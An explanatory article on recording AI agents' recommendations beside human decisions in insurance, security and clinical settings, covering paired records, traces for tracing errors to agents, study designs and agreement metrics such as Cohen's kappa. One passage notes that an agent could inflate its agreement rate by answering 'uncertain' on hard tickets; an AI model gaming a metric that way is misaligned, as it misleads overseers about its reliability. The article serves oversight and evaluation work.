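# Logging AI Agents' Recommendations Against Human Decisions: Measuring Agreement and Tracing Errors to Agents

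## What is recorded when agents recommend and people decide

Many organisations now let AI agents recommend a decision that a person then makes. An insurer's agents review a claim and propose paying or refusing it, and a claims handler settles it. A security team's agent investigates an alert and drafts a verdict, and an analyst signs the report. An organisation that records both the recommendation and the decision can count how often they match. If it also records what each agent did, it can review a bad recommendation and look for the agent that made the error.

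An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that can use tools and choose its own next action. The tools are usually ordinary ones, such as a database query, a web search or a request to another company's system. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for logging such programs, describes an agent as able to plan and execute tasks "in a self-directed fashion". This self-direction separates an agent from a plain chatbot. Given a claim number, an agent can fetch the file, find the policy number in it and look up the policy without a person specifying each step.

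A multi-agent workflow divides a job among several agents, each with a narrow task. The insurer Allianz uses one in Australia to process claims under 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes the workflow's seven agents. A planner agent starts the run, and a cyber agent monitors data security. Other agents check that the policy covers spoiled food, that the weather matches the claim and that nothing points to fraud, and a payout agent calculates the sum. An audit agent then summarises what the others decided for an employee, who makes the payment decision. Allianz says the claim reaches this human review less than five minutes after filing.

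Allianz says it keeps an employee in the process, even though the rest takes minutes and the sums are small, because someone must be responsible for the decision. By the company's own account of its product, it never automates a payout decision, and a claims professional answers for each one. The same reason appears outside insurance. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on fourteen months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, where staff sort through alerts about possible intrusions. The researchers built an agent that investigates an alert and drafts the report. They point out that the analyst must still close the ticket and bear the responsibility, even if the agent supplied wrong information.

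They also found a reason for people to decide that has less to do with blame, which is that analysts knew things the agent could not look up. The agent called 40 alerts "uncertain", and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one alert pattern, a type of network tunnel that looks odd in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but none of the agent's tools could provide that information. The EU's AI Act also points towards human decisions for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 calls for human overseers who can disregard or override a system's output.

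*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows on the automation platform n8n, reports that most of them connect a language model's output to an action with no explicit human step in between. These workflows produce no human decision to log, so no one can measure how often people agree with the model.

### One claim and the records it leaves

A hypothetical home insurer uses three agents. An extraction agent reads the claim documents and pulls out the facts. A policy agent checks those facts against the customer's cover, and a recommendation agent proposes "pay" or "refuse". A claims handler sees the proposal, can open the documents, and decides whether to pay.

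Each claim is a case, meaning one item that needs a decision. Case 2041 is a claim for a burst pipe. The customer's cover began on 15 March 2026 and the pipe burst on 3 April. The customer wrote the date on the claim form in British format, 03/04/2026. The extraction agent reads the first number as the month and records 4 March. It then correctly reads the plumber's invoice as an emergency call-out on 3 April.

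The policy agent's input now shows a pipe that burst on 4 March and an emergency plumber who came thirty days later. That gap should raise a doubt, but the agent only compares the date of loss with the start of cover, and it reports that the loss came eleven days before cover began. The recommendation agent therefore proposes "refuse". The handler opens the form, compares it with the invoice, works out the real date and pays the claim.

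The recommendation is what the workflow proposes for a case before any person acts on it, and the decision is what the responsible person finally does. In this example, the workflow recommended "refuse" and the handler decided "pay". The decision is also an override, because the handler had seen the recommendation and decided differently. In a silent run, where agents process live cases but nobody who decides sees their output, the same mismatch would be a disagreement but not an override.

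The log entry that holds both answers for the same case is the paired record. For case 2041 it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 2041 |
| Recommendation | Refuse |
| Time of recommendation | 7 April 2026, 10:02 |
| Workflow version | 1.3 |
| Handler saw the recommendation | Yes |
| Decision | Pay |
| Time of decision | 7 April 2026, 10:40 |
| Handler's reason | Pipe burst on 3 April, after cover began |

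Insurers' own designs could include such an entry. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes a system in which a human underwriter must authorise every decision before it binds the insurer, and an audit log keeps the AI's analysis, the human's actions and the final decision. Allianz has announced work with the AI company Anthropic on systems that log every decision with its rationale and data source.

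In the security centre, the agent's software stored its messages, its tool calls and the raw responses to them, while the ticketing system stored the analyst's report. Banstola and colleagues matched the two records for 108 tickets and classified each verdict, the agent's and the analyst's, as benign, uncertain or malicious.

The verdicts matched on 72 tickets, or 67%. Analysts kept the agent's recommended action on 74 tickets (69%) but reused some or all of its draft text on 98 (91%). When they overrode the agent, they typically kept its write-up of the investigation and cut the closing sentences that proposed an action. Logging only whether analysts used the draft would therefore have put agreement at about nine in ten, so the recommendation needs its own field in the paired record, separate from the draft text.

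The paired record for case 2041 has nothing in it about the extraction agent or the policy agent. Their work is in the trace, the ordered record of every step in one run of the workflow. A step is one action by one agent, with its input and its output. The run that ended in "refuse" took five:

| Step | Agent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extraction | Claim form, with the date 03/04/2026 | Burst pipe; policy number; date of loss 4 March 2026 |
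| 2 | Extraction | Plumber's invoice | Emergency call-out on 3 April 2026 |
| 3 | Policy | Policy number | Policy includes burst pipes; cover begins 15 March 2026 |
| 4 | Policy | Outputs of steps 1 to 3 | Not covered: loss before cover began |
| 5 | Recommendation | Output of step 4 | Refuse |

In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a completed trace contains all the "spans", or recorded operations, of a run. Under the OpenTelemetry draft, a span can be as small as a single use of a tool or as large as a whole call to an agent, so two firms can log the same run and count different numbers of steps.

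The draft has fields for the agent's name, identifier, version and underlying model. Recording the model's input messages is opt-in. If an insurer doesn't opt in, its trace could include the policy agent's name and version, but the agent's own entry might not show the date it received.

A handoff, the passing of information or control from one agent to another, occurs between steps 2 and 3 and again between steps 4 and 5. Developers often use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's *Handoffs* defines it as one agent delegating a task to another, as when a customer-support agent transfers a conversation to a refund agent. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with a design in which a manager agent calls specialists for limited tasks and keeps control of the reply. The broader sense is more useful for tracing errors, because an agent can pass a wrong date to another under either design.

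### Two questions for the records

The insurer needs to find out how often the agents and the handlers agree and, when the agents were wrong, which agent caused the error.

To measure agreement, the insurer needs only the recommendation and the decision from each case. Case 2041 counts as one mismatch. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the two match under a stated rule, and the insurer calculates it the same way whether three agents or thirty produced the recommendations. Refinements such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, also use only the recommendations and decisions.

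Agreement means that the agents' answer matches the handler's, while accuracy means that an answer is correct. The paired record for case 2041 shows that the agents and the handler gave different answers. Showing that the agents were wrong requires other evidence, in this case the plumber's invoice.

Finding the agent that caused an error requires a trace of the agents' intermediate outputs as well as the paired record. Suppose the insurer had kept only the paired record. The handler's reason points to a date, but several faults could have produced the same refusal. The extraction agent could have misread the form, the policy agent could have looked up the wrong policy, with a later start of cover, or the recommendation agent could have reversed a finding of "covered". In each case, the paired record would show "refuse" followed by "pay".

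Even the trace needs careful reading, because the date comparison in step 4 is sound, and so is step 5, given what the recommendation agent received. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026), which deals with insurance risk modelling, raises the general concern that one agent's error can pass into later stages and be hard to detect there.

Some errors change neither the agents' recommendation nor the human's decision. Suppose case 2042 has the same misread date, but the customer's cover began in 2024. The misread date and the correct one both fall within the cover, so the agents propose "pay" and the handler pays. The paired record counts as agreement, so nobody has a reason to check the trace, where the extraction agent's mistake is recorded.

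*InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, gives a rough idea of how often a model makes the right decision despite misjudging a rule. It tested six language models on 3,780 synthetic insurance claim files. A file involves about 23 true-or-false judgements on average, each on a single rule. These lead to three broader findings (whether the contract and the claimant qualify, what happened and why, and whether the policy covers it) and then to a decision on whether to pay. Depending on the model, between 48% and 67% of all cases combined a correct final decision with at least one wrong judgement on a rule.

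The most accurate model on single rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 95.5% of them correctly but got every rule right in only 36.9% of cases. The second figure is less bad than it sounds. If errors were independent, 23 judgements at 95.5% accuracy each would all be right only about 35% of the time. With that many judgements per claim, at least one mistake is normal, and many of the mistakes will be as harmless as the one in case 2042.

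This test also differs from a working chain of agents in that the models judged the rules, the larger findings and the final decision in separate requests, and their rule judgements did not feed into the later answers. A wrong rule judgement therefore could not mislead the final decision as the wrong date misled the policy agent. Where each agent builds on the last, more errors should reach the final decision, and the share that stays hidden could well be smaller than 48%.

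In *InsClaimBench*, the reverse also occurred in 2% to 5% of cases, where a model got every rule right but the final decision wrong. An insurer that checked only the early steps would miss these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's final decision was wrong in 63% of cases where it was wrong about whether the contract and claimant qualified, and in 42% of cases where it was wrong about what had happened and why. These are only associations, because the model answered in separate requests and one answer could not have caused another. Even so, the agent that makes the most mistakes may not be the one behind the most bad recommendations.

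In case 2041, two agents made errors. The extraction agent introduced the wrong date at step 1, and at step 4 the policy agent did not flag that this date contradicted the date of the plumber's visit, which was among its inputs. Correcting either error would have prevented the refusal. Which step counts as the decisive step, the one held responsible for the failure, depends on the definition the insurer adopts. A common definition is the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which here is step 1.

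## Ways to record recommendations beside human decisions

The handler in case 2041 saw the agents' "refuse" before deciding to pay. If the insurer had hidden the recommendation, the log would contain the same two answers, but the agents could not have influenced the handler. This matters even more when the answers match. A handler who reads "pay" and then pays may have decided independently or may have gone along with the agents. An organisation therefore has to decide who sees what, and in which order, before it logs its first case.

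Five designs cover most of the options. Each stores the basic paired record and needs a few extra fields.

### Silent run

In a silent run, the software stores each recommendation hidden from the people who decide, and someone later matches it to their decision by case number. Most published examples come from medicine, where the design has several names. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation". *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) places the design second in a three-stage scheme of ethics review, after development on old data and before any use in care.

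The log should also record when the agents read the case data and who opened the stored recommendations. Each recommendation should be stored before the decision is made or the outcome occurs. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes this approach at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. When each child was admitted, the software predicted the length of stay and stored the prediction where clinicians couldn't see it. The researchers then compared the predictions with the actual stays for 1,052 admissions over six months.

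Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, report that a silent run of an image classifier exposed a serious fault. The classifier had no agents in it, but the recording problem is the same. The team, at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, had trained it to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys with hydronephrosis, a swelling caused by poor drainage of urine, were obstructed and would need an operation. Some infants with the condition recover without treatment and others need surgery, and doctors usually follow them with an ultrasound every three to six months for several years.

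They measured it by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of obstructed kidneys that the model catches against the share of unobstructed kidneys that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for a flag moves from strict to lenient. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Pick one obstructed and one unobstructed kidney at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the obstructed one the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

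AUC = P(obstructed scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and so does a model that gives every kidney the same score, because every comparison is then a tie.

The model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinicians treated their patients as usual, while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and later collected the decisions to operate. The AUC was 0.50 on these 523 kidney observations from 150 patients. At the threshold the team had set in advance, the model classed every kidney as obstructed.

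The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The new images were also PNG files, while the original ones were JPEGs. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model on them raised it to 0.85.

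The team then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidney observations from 202 patients, in which the AUC was 0.91. Kwong and colleagues credit the recovery to correcting all three problems, but their figures suggest that fixing the file format accounted for almost all of it. A version of the model without age and side reached an AUC of 0.84 on the first silent set and 0.92 on the second. The test on the original data could not have exposed the file format problem because all of those images were JPEGs.

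The AUC in this trial measured agreement with the surgeons, because "obstructed" meant that the patient had an operation. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate can depend on the family's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines. Hiding the predictions from the surgeons still helped, because a high score might otherwise have led to an operation, which would then have counted as confirmation of the score.

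*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run used mainly to estimate workload. The AI system can detect 124 kinds of finding on a chest X-ray, and seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester had to choose which findings should move an X-ray up the reporting queue. The system processed 13,802 consecutive X-rays referred by family doctors in June and July 2024, and no clinician saw the output. It would have prioritised 10.8% of the X-rays with 18 findings selected and 37.9% with 41. The clinicians chose 32 findings, which would have prioritised 21.6%.

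The run was too short to find out which of these patients had cancer. To estimate how many cancers each choice would catch, Bramley and colleagues used a separate set of 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, and the 32 findings caught 95.9% of them. This set left out cancers for which the original radiology report described no abnormality, so the 95.9% doesn't measure how well the findings would catch cancers that radiologists missed.

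They assumed that 1% of the X-rays in the silent run showed a detectable cancer. Some of their results hardly depend on this assumption. Specificity, the share of cancer-free X-rays that the system leaves in the ordinary queue, stays between 78.7% and 79.9% if the true figure is anywhere from 0.5% to 2%. But the share of prioritised X-rays that show cancer, which they put at 4.4%, would range from about 2.2% to 8.9%. Radiologists would need real diagnoses to know how often a flag will be a false alarm. The paper's affiliations include Annalise.ai, which makes the system.

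Researchers have also begun silent runs of agents built on language models. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that reads patient documents and recommends treatment for blood cancers. For one month, the agent made its recommendations the day before the hospital's tumour board met to decide on treatment, and the specialists on the board did not see them. The agent's recommendations matched the board's decisions in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%).

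Silent runs have no settled standard. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development. It treats silent runs as a bridge between development and live use, and describes the evidence from this phase as conceptually unsettled.

A silent run can't measure how people respond to recommendations, because nobody sees them. It may also end long before the outcome that matters. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the final one. An insurer could record whether a customer appeals within a month, although this would miss customers who accept a wrong refusal.

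### Independent parallel decisions

An organisation can freeze a case file and give the same copy to the agents and to a person. The software shows neither side the other's answer until it has locked both. In a silent run, by contrast, the handler works the case as usual and can phone the customer or ask a colleague.

The log should record an identifier for the exact version of the file, when each side received it, and when each answer was locked. It should also identify the person, because this design allows several people to judge the same case. An agreement rate of 83% between handlers and agents looks unremarkable if two handlers agree with each other on only 85% of claims, but poor if they agree on 98%.

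*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* compared a tumour board with two language models on 17 patients. One model matched the board on whether to aim for a cure in 16 cases, and the other in 10. In one case, a model flagged a scan finding that nobody had yet followed up, and the board substantially changed its recommendation. The change may well have helped the patient, but the new recommendation was no longer independent of the model. If a log kept only the final version, the model's influence would be counted as independent agreement.

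The design takes a lot of staff time, because people have to decide cases again or under test conditions. They may also take more care in a test than they would late in a day of handling claims, or less care if no payment depends on the result. Even when the agent and the human handler see the same file, an experienced handler knows things that aren't in it.

### Deciding first, then seeing the recommendation

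In this design, the handler records a first decision and the software locks it. The software shows the recommendation only after that, and the handler then makes a final decision, which can keep or change the first. The log must include both decisions, the time of each, and the time the recommendation appeared. The lock is essential because a handler who could edit the first decision after seeing the recommendation might quietly change it to match.

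The informative cases are those where the first decision and the recommendation differ. Once adjudication has established which was right, each falls into one of four groups. Suppose the insurer logs 1,000 claims, all with a simple choice between "pay" and "refuse", and the two differ on 100:

| | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Handler switched to it | 36 | 10 |
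| Handler held the first decision | 24 | 30 |

The overall switching rate is 46%, but the insurer learns more by splitting it:

- Switching when the recommendation was right: 36 / (36 + 24) = 60%
- Switching when the recommendation was wrong: 10 / (10 + 30) = 25%

The 24 claims where handlers kept a wrong first decision despite a correct recommendation are under-reliance, and the 10 where they gave up a correct first decision for a wrong recommendation are over-reliance. Ideally, handlers would switch to 100% of correct recommendations and 0% of wrong ones. Handlers who switched at random would have roughly equal rates, so the gap of 35 percentage points measures how well these handlers distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. Seeing the recommendations led them to correct 36 decisions and to change 10 from right to wrong, a net gain of 26 correct decisions in 1,000.

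With more than two possible answers, the handler and the agent can both be wrong, or the handler can switch to a third answer. These cases need their own rows. For amounts of money, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the change in the person's answer divided by the gap between their first answer and the recommendation. If a handler first sets a payout of £800, sees a recommendation of £1,000 and settles on £900, the weight of advice is 100 / 200, or 0.5.

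Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied a similar sequence at 16 clinics in Kenya. Staff could write their notes on a patient, press a button to send them to a language model, read its feedback and then revise. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits. The model's feedback led to no changes in 62% of them, minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%.

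The reviewers judged that 115 of the responses contained potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians fully adopted 25 of these, partly adopted 42, and did not act on the other 48. They therefore switched towards potentially harmful advice in 58% of these cases, although follow-up reviews found no patient who was harmed as a result.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians took up harmful advice more readily than helpful advice, but their figures don't quite support the comparison. The reviewers found 118 records in which the model's response had fully or partly removed a risk in the original notes and 548 in which a risk remained, which gives 18%. The 58% is a share of harmful recommendations, while the 18% is a share of risky notes, whether or not the model had proposed a usable remedy. For a fair comparison, the study would have needed to count the helpful recommendations that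 clinicians received and ignored.

The Kenyan system also sent the clinician's notes to the model, so the model's advice depended partly on the clinician's first decision. An error or omission in the notes could affect both the decision and the advice. An insurer that wants independent recommendations should keep the handler's first decision out of the agents' input.

People also sometimes change their minds on a second look at a case even without seeing a recommendation, so a switch may not be the effect of one. The insurer can estimate how often this happens by asking handlers to reconsider a random sample of claims without showing them anything new. Handlers may also put little effort into a first answer if they know that a recommendation is coming, which would make the recommendations look more useful than they are.

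### Showing the recommendation first and logging overrides

The insurer in the running example uses this design, the simplest of the five. It fits the ordinary working day and yields an override rate. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on agents in smaller companies, includes this rate among the measures a business should track.

The times when a recommendation was ready and when the handler decided don't show when the handler read the recommendation. In case 2041, the recommendation was ready at 10:02 and the handler decided at 10:40. If the handler opened it at 10:05, checking the claim took 35 minutes. If the handler had already worked through the documents and opened the recommendation at 10:39, it can have had little influence on the decision. The log should therefore also record when the recommendation appeared on screen, exactly what the screen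 displayed, which documents the handler opened and when, the reason for any override, and any later reversal of the decision.

Even with these records, nobody can tell what the handler would have decided alone. A falling override rate might mean that the agents have improved or that the handlers have stopped checking. The list of opened documents helps distinguish between the two. If handlers once opened the claim form in nine cases out of ten and now open it in three out of ten, the higher agreement is weak evidence that the agents are better.

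Reasons for overrides also get worse if they take time to enter. When accepting takes one click and overriding requires a paragraph, a busy handler has an incentive to accept. Some will accept the recommendation and correct the payment later in another system, where the log won't record the correction.

### Randomising the display across cases

The insurer can measure how recommendations affect handlers' decisions by running the agents on every claim and randomly choosing whether the handler sees the recommendation. Because claims are assigned at random, a difference in decisions between the two groups that is larger than chance would produce is an effect of showing the recommendation. If handlers and agents agree on 80% of claims when recommendations are hidden and 90% when they are visible, showing them accounts for about 10 percentage points of agreement. Finding out whether the extra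 matches are better decisions requires adjudication.

The log has to contain the result and time of the draw, the probability used, and whether the handler opened the recommendation. The analysis should compare the groups as the draw formed them. Comparing handlers who opened the recommendation with those who didn't would bring back the bias that randomisation removes, since handlers may open it mainly for difficult claims.

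Detecting a small effect takes many claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 80% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, the insurer would need about 900 claims in each group. What handlers learn in one group can also affect their decisions in the other. A handler who learns from visible recommendations that the agents always query missing receipts may begin to query them on hidden claims too, which shrinks the measured difference. Assigning whole teams to one condition reduces this spillover, but then differences between the teams get mixed up with the effect of showing recommendations.

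A related method randomises the source of each answer and hides it from reviewers. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 past patient visits. For each visit they saw a list of diagnoses and orders from one of two models or from the clinicians who had treated the patient, without knowing which. They marked what they disagreed with and what was missing. Hiding the source prevents reviewers from favouring or penalising an answer because a machine produced it, so the method suits adjudication, but it doesn't measure how recommendations change live decisions.

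### Agents that act during a silent run

The three agents in the running example only read and recommend. Suppose a new version of the workflow can also email customers, and case 2043 is a claim for a stolen bicycle with no receipt. The policy agent tries to email the customer to ask for one. In a silent run, the software must block the email because the system is supposed to have no effect on customers.

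After the block, the run no longer follows the course it would have taken in live service, so the agents' later recommendations respond to a situation that never arose. The customer might have sent a receipt, sent a forged one or withdrawn the claim, and the agents' next steps would have depended on what the customer did.

There are several ways to continue, each with a drawback. The software can return a false message that the email was sent, but the agent may then wait for a reply that cannot come, treat the silence as a refusal to cooperate and recommend "refuse". The software can instead direct the agent's changes to a copy of the claims database. This works for internal records, because the agent can read back what it wrote, but it cannot supply the customer's reply to the email. If the handler happened to ask the customer for the same receipt, the insurer could pass the real reply to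 the agent, though the agent would then benefit from the handler's work.

It is safer to stop the run at the first blocked action and judge only what came before it, including whether asking for a receipt was sensible. The log should contain the full action the agent attempted, its time and step number, and any response the agent received. If the insurer lets a run continue, it should mark every later step as simulated.

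Dropping these runs would also bias the results. Suppose 300 of 1,000 silent runs hit a blocked action, and the agents match the handler on 665 of the other 700, or 95%. Those 700 are likely to be easier claims with complete documents. Across all 1,000, the agreement rate in live use could be anywhere from 66.5%, if every blocked run would have ended in a mismatch, to 96.5%, if none would have.

An organisation can avoid the problem by choosing what it tests. Koch and Wellbrock distinguish "read-first" agents, which search, compare and draft but cannot write to company systems, from "prepare-and-approve" agents, which prepare emails or records for a person to confirm. A read-first agent can go through a silent run almost unchanged, as long as its reading has no side effects. For example, opening a claim may lock it for the handler. With a prepare-and-approve agent, the run is sound until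 the agent needs the result of an approved action to continue.

### Faults that affect every design

Some teams don't store the recommendations and later run the agents again on old cases. By then the claim file may contain the handler's decision, which the agents can read. The model or the prompt may also have changed, and even small changes in wording can affect the recommendations. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared three chatbots with a hospital team on whether to treat brain aneurysms that had not burst. When the prompt described the patient in the third person, Gemini leaned towards treatment more than the team did. This leaning disappeared in every version written in the patient's own voice. A team that reworded its prompt before regenerating old recommendations could therefore get a different pattern of disagreement from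 the one its staff would have faced. Regenerated recommendations should be labelled and excluded from the agreement rate.

Agents and people also often work from different information. In the hydronephrosis trial, the model judged still images from a single visit, while the clinicians followed the same children over time and could order further tests. In the blood cancer trial, a laboratory result that arrived on the morning of the meeting would have reached the board but not the agent. A mismatch in such a case may not reflect how well either side reasoned. If the log includes a copy of what the agents read and a list of the sources the person consulted, a reviewer can separate these cases from the rest.

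Results can't be combined safely unless the log records which model version produced each recommendation. The hydronephrosis team changed its model between the two silent trials, so a single average across both would not show how either version performed. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers eye-imaging products, found that only 35 of 131 studies reported the model version. Longo and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as requiring high-risk systems to log timestamps, model version identifiers and the inputs to each run. In a workflow with several agents, the log also has to include the version of each agent's prompt and tools, because a change to the extraction agent alone can change the final recommendation.

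Finally, people may choose which cases the agents see. Clinicians in Kenya used the tool in 46.8% of visits, and in the first month the share ranged from 29.3% at one clinic to 53.7% at another. If they used it mainly when they were unsure, the reviewed visits would be harder than average. If they skipped it when they were rushed, visits from the busiest hours would be missing. An insurer can avoid these gaps by running the agents on every claim in the background and logging which recommendations handlers ask to see. It can then compare those claims with the rest.

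### Matching the design to the question

None of the five designs establishes who was right without adjudication or a later outcome. They differ in what they reveal about agreement and influence:

| Design | How often do people and agents agree without influence? | Do people switch after seeing a recommendation? | How often do people override in daily work? | What does showing recommendations change? |
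|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Yes, with people's usual information | No | No | No |
| Independent parallel decisions | Yes, with the same file for both | No | No | No |
| Decide first, then revise | Yes, from the locked first decisions | Yes, case by case | No, because the first decision alters the task | Partly, since a second look can also change minds |
| Recommendation first, overrides logged | No | No, because there is no first decision | Yes | No |
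| Randomised display | Yes, from the hidden cases | Only on average | Yes, from the visible cases | Yes, on average |

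## Calculating the agreement rate

The agreement rate is the number of cases where the agent's recommendation matched the human's decision, divided by the number of cases that have both. The rule for what counts as a match needs thought, because different rules can give very different rates for the same records.

Suppose the agents recommend paying £1,000 for a water-damaged carpet and the handler pays £800. This is a match if the insurer compares only "pay" and "refuse", but a mismatch if it compares amounts to the pound. With a tolerance of 10% of the recommended sum it is still a mismatch, and with 25% it is a match. None of these rules is wrong, but the insurer should choose one before it looks at the results, because afterwards it could pick whichever gives the rate it was hoping for.

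### Three rates from the same tickets

The 108 tickets from the university security centre show how much the rule matters. Banstola and colleagues collected them between late April and the end of July 2026. Six analysts supplied 42, 39, 19, 4, 3 and 1 tickets. The analysts chose which alerts to give the agent and read its draft before filing their own reports, so the agreement rates include any influence the draft had on their reports.

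For each ticket, the researchers answered 30 yes-or-no questions about the agent's work and the analyst's report, such as whether the analyst had reused the draft word for word or replaced a proposed action with no action. Two researchers coded the first 30 tickets separately, compared their answers and tightened the definitions. They then coded the other 78 separately and gave the same answer on 2,322 of 2,340 questions (99.2%). They settled the rest between them.

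The rates given earlier were 91% for text, 67% for verdicts and 69% for recommended actions. The 91% includes any reuse of the draft text. Analysts reused the draft word for word on 35 tickets and in part on 63, so a rule that required the whole text would have given 32%. The researchers also scored how similar each report was to its draft, and the median was 96.7%. Reports that analysts wrote from scratch still scored about 50%, because they named the same addresses and machines as the draft.

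To get the 69% for recommended actions, the researchers counted an action as kept unless the analyst replaced it with no action. On 38 of the 74 tickets counted as kept, the agent had found the alert benign and proposed nothing, so there was nothing to remove. On the 70 tickets that the agent called uncertain or malicious, analysts kept the action on 36, or 51%.

The agreement rates for verdicts and actions are close, but they measure different things. On two tickets, the analyst agreed that the activity was malicious but removed the recommended action because someone had already disabled the account or the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

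### The verdict table and Cohen's kappa

The counts that Banstola and colleagues report are enough to rebuild the full table of verdicts. The agent called 38 tickets benign, 40 uncertain and 30 malicious. Analysts closed 26 of the 40 uncertain tickets as benign and left 12 as uncertain, so they closed the other two as malicious. The verdicts were directly opposed on seven tickets, and each time the agent had said "malicious" and the analyst "benign". One more ticket went from malicious to uncertain. The total of 72 matches fixes the remaining cells:

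| Agent's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

Banstola and colleagues found only one clear agent error among the seven opposed verdicts. The alert included a reference to a malware sample as background, and the agent wrongly reported that the sample had been found on the machine. They considered the other six judgement calls, five of which were about how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when its traffic matched a known attack pattern.

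Some verdicts would match even if someone shuffled the analysts' verdicts at random among the tickets. The agent called 35.2% of tickets benign and the analysts 65.7%, so after a shuffle both verdicts would be "benign" on about 0.352 × 0.657 = 23.1% of tickets. The same calculation gives 4.5% for "uncertain" and 6.2% for "malicious". Chance agreement is the sum, 33.8%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts chance agreement, p_e, from the observed agreement, p_o, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

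κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.667 − 0.338) / (1 − 0.338) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. Agreement between the agent and the analysts was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect.

### What to do with "uncertain"

Of the 36 mismatched verdicts, 29 involve an "uncertain" on one side. The rate depends heavily on how the centre treats them:

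| Treatment of "uncertain" | Tickets | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an answer of its own | 108 | 67% | 0.50 |
| As half a match with either other answer | 108 | 80% | 0.57 |
| As "malicious" | 108 | 69% | 0.44 |
| As "benign" | 108 | 91% | 0.75 |
| Ticket left out if either side said it | 67 | 90% | 0.78 |

An uncertain ticket belongs with the malicious ones if it goes to a senior analyst for more work, and with the benign ones if the centre closes it and does nothing.

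Leaving these tickets out gives the highest kappa, but it is also the easiest rule to abuse. It discards 41 of the 108 tickets, and an agent could push its agreement rate towards 100% by answering "uncertain" whenever a ticket looked hard. An organisation that uses this rule should publish both the agreement rate and the share of cases it left out.

Merging answers has a smaller effect in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), where two people reviewed an agent's findings. Kappa between the reviewers was 0.35 when they could accept, edit or reject a finding, and 0.40 when the researchers merged "edit" and "reject". On research grants, one reviewer often edited a finding that the other rejected.

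In the security centre, much of the gap comes from one kind of alert. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved the network tunnels described earlier, which are ordinary among students. A sample alert shows why the agent was cautious. It reports traffic to a web address made of four common words, and includes a warning that a known group of attackers uses such addresses and a request for the centre to confirm that the activity is legitimate.

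If the agent had called those 15 tickets benign, the verdicts would have matched on 87 of 108, or 81%. Adding a sentence about student tunnels to the agent's instructions might produce that result. But an agent that treated every tunnel as benign would also miss one set up by an intruder.

### When almost every claim ends in payment

The insurer's claims are more lopsided than the security tickets. Suppose it has 1,000 paired records:

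| | Handler pays | Handler refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents recommend "pay" | 915 | 35 | 950 |
| Agents recommend "refuse" | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate is (915 + 15) / 1,000 = 93%. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.26. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) suggests that kappa is often easier to understand through disagreements. Here the two sides disagree on 7% of claims and would disagree on 9.5% by chance, so their disagreement rate is only about a quarter lower than expected by chance.

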